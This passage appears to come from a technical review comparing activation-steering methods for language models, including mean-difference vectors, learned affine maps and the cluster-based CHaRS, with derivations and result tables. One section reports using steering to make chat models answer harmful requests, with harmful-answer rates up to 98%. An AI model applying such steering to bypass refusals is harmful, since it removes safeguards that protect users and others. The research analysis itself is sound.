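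FLAS and HyperSteer are both newer methods that beat prompting on AxBench's own score. HyperSteer, another network that generates steering vectors from descriptions, scored 0.742 and 1.091 on the two models for concepts in its training data, but it scored below prompting on unseen concepts. Yang's results make these gains less important, since the AxBench score leaves out most of the side effects Yang measured.

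### The theoretical case for the mean

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that δ is the best constant vector for turning each source state into its own target, if one measures the error by squared distance. For any vector v,

average of ‖y − x − v‖² = ‖v − δ‖² + average of ‖y − x − δ‖².

Only the first term depends on v, and it is zero when v = δ. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

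The theorem does not compare δ with learned maps. With unlimited data, the best affine map has an error at least as low as that of adding δ, because x + δ is itself an affine map. The theorem is also about offline fit, so it does not establish that δ has the strongest effect on the model's output.

Im and Li therefore tested the mean difference, δ, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using seven behaviours such as corrigibility and refusal. They compared it with a linear classifier's direction and two directions of greatest variance. On multiple-choice questions, δ gave the intended answer a higher average probability than the other three directions did for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the average was 86% with δ and 79% with the classifier's direction.

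Part of this advantage may come from the vectors' lengths. Im and Li scaled the variance directions to length one and the classifier's vector to one standard deviation, then allowed multipliers up to 3. They observe that the classifier's vector points in a similar direction to δ but is much shorter, so it might have performed as well with a larger multiplier.

The results for free text were mixed. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, and Im and Li measured the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting each vector. The gap was larger for the mean difference on four behaviours and for the classifier direction on three. Averaged over all seven, it was 1.1 points for the mean difference and 1.7 for the classifier direction, mostly because the classifier direction produced such a large gap on corrigibility.

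On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the intended answer, Im and Li found that the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the classifier direction raised it by 1 to 12. A state already near the target does not need the full push δ, so a state-dependent correction could help here.

However, the reported losses are hard to reconcile with the main results. For corrigibility, a 44-point loss on these questions is compatible with an 86% average on all questions only if the unsteered model favoured the intended answer less than a third of the time. But accuracy was 62% whether Im and Li added or subtracted one of the variance directions, which suggests that unsteered accuracy was also about 62%. They may have used different steering strengths when measuring the losses and the main results.

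### Why a few examples favour the mean

Estimating a mean takes far fewer examples than estimating a matrix. If the differences y − x have total variance V around their true mean, estimating δ from n pairs adds an average squared error of V/n, regardless of the states' dimension. With 100 pairs, this raises the average squared error on new pairs by 1%.

A full matrix needs d coefficients for every output coordinate, where d is the number of source coordinates. If the states are roughly Gaussian and the true relation is linear, ordinary least squares multiplies the error that even the best map would leave by about n/(n − d), for n well above d. Let g be the gain over δ that the map would have with unlimited data. Its error on new pairs is about

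(1 − g)V · n/(n − d),

compared with about V for δ. The map therefore predicts better only if

n > d/g.

With Llama-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates and a possible gain of 0.25, this requires more than 16,384 pairs. If the correction depends on only eight directions, chosen before seeing the data, d is 8 and just over 32 pairs are enough. Choosing the directions from the same pairs requires more pairs.

These numbers apply to regression without a penalty. With few pairs, a strong penalty on A − I limits how much the map can help or harm. Real states may also vary mainly in a few directions, so fewer pairs than the formula gives may be enough.

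Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for Linear-AcT's result on AxBench, because each coordinate needs only one slope. With 72 roughly Gaussian values in each group, the error in each slope is about 12%. Across all coordinates, this adds only about half as much squared error as the uncertainty in δ. A larger factor may be that Jin and colleagues fitted the slopes to averages over whole answers but applied them to individual tokens, which usually deviate further from the mean and so receive larger corrections.

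Yang and colleagues also tested how much data each method needs by training on 6, 12, 36 or 72 of the 144 examples per concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its full effect with a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the all-layer token-specific method needed more. A large share of a small effect can still be small, so this does not show that the mean difference steered better than those methods at every sample size.

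The argument also applies less directly to maps trained through the model's output. LoReFT learns from 72 positive answers per concept, but each answer has many tokens, and each token helps determine a small number of parameters.

### Inputs that need different pushes

More data doesn't help a fixed vector when different inputs need different pushes. Suppose half of the source states lie around (−5, 0) and should move to (−5, 3), while the other half lie around (5, 0) and should move to (5, −3). The required pushes, (0, 3) and (0, −3), average to zero, so the mean difference δ is zero and steering with it has no effect at any strength.

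A linear map can solve this example by adding −0.6 times the first coordinate to the second. But if a third group at (0, 0) also needed the push (0, −3), no linear map could give all three groups the right push.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) proposes CHaRS, a nonlinear method for such cases. It builds the push in four steps.

1. Divide the source states into K clusters and the target states into another K, with centres aᵢ and bⱼ.
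2. Match the two sets of clusters by optimal transport, which finds the share Pᵢⱼ of states to move from source cluster i to target cluster j. Nearby clusters get larger shares, and a smoothing term lets one cluster match several others.
3. Give each pair of clusters its own mean difference, bⱼ − aᵢ.
4. For a new state x, average these differences, with weights proportional to Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/2σ²), so that nearby source clusters count most.

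If σ is very large, all source clusters count in proportion to their size, and the average push is δ. If σ is small, the nearest cluster determines each state's push. Abdullaev and colleagues base σ on the median squared distance from x to the centres. The usual version of this rule sets σ² equal to that median, which gives a centre at half the median squared distance only 28% more weight than one at the median, apart from differences in cluster size. The method's pushes may therefore differ only slightly from δ.

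Under the full theory, each pair of clusters would have its own covariance map. Abdullaev and colleagues use simple shifts instead, because covariance estimates from small samples are noisy and applying the maps during generation takes a lot of compute.

The main test was whether steering could make chat models answer harmful requests. The source set was 416 harmful requests, the target set was 512 ordinary instructions, and the test set was another 104 harmful requests. A classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not. General ability is the average score on five short benchmarks.

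| Model | Harmful answers, mean difference | Harmful answers, CHaRS | General ability, unsteered | General ability, mean difference | General ability, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 91.3% | 98.1% | 71.1 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 66.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.0% | 79.8% | 60.8 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.4% | 95.2% | 66.1 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.3% | 95.2% | 70.3 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
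| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.2% | 95.2% | 73.9 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 89.4% | 76.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

On each of the seven models, CHaRS produced harmful answers to between one and seven more of the 104 requests than the mean difference did. The two methods' damage to general ability differed by no more than one point. The individual gains are small. Their consistency across models strengthens the result, but less than it would if the models had been tested on different requests. Abdullaev and colleagues tested their own method, so the comparison still needs an independent repeat.

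The experiment does not show that the correction must be nonlinear. When there are far more coordinates than clusters, an affine map whose correction has rank K − 1 can usually send each source centre to its own chosen target. A second version of CHaRS keeps only the leading directions in which the cluster-specific pushes differ. It performed about as well as the full method, which suggests that few directions are enough. A low-rank linear map fitted on the same states would be the natural comparison.

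### Comparisons by type of map

The table lists the main tests of learned steering interventions, including those run by the methods' inventors. Only Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the interventions to produce text of equal quality before comparing their effects.

| Type of intervention | Was δ a control? | Matched strength or side effect? | Free text? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge map on paired states (*Iterative Matrix Steering*) | No | No | Sample answers only | Unknown |
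| Token-specific strength (Heyman and Vandeputte) | Yes | Yes, equal coherence | Yes | Learned method, largely because of the trained direction |
| Diagonal map (Rodríguez and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | About equal on toxicity |
| Diagonal map on AxBench (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, with copied scores | No, each tuned for its best score | Yes | δ, slightly, at the same layer |
| Covariance map for toxicity (Singh and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Map reduced toxicity more but made text less fluent |
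| Covariance map for facts (Scialanga and colleagues) | Yes, at α = 1 only | No | Answers to questions | Map |
| MidSteer (Gaintseva and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| LoReFT (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | No, four layers against one | Yes | Map |
| Matrix on the final state (Han and colleagues) | No, trained score offsets instead | No | Yes | Unknown against δ |
| LinEAS (Rodríguez and colleagues) | Yes, at α = 1 only | No | Yes | Unclear, because δ was poorly tuned |
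| Fixed Jacobian direction (Ayyub and Strand) | Yes | No | Partly | Jacobian direction |
| Cluster-specific push (Abdullaev and colleagues) | Yes | No, but general ability was similar | Yes | Cluster-specific push, by 1 to 7 points |
| Nonlinear flow (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, with copied scores | No | Yes | Flow, by a wide margin |
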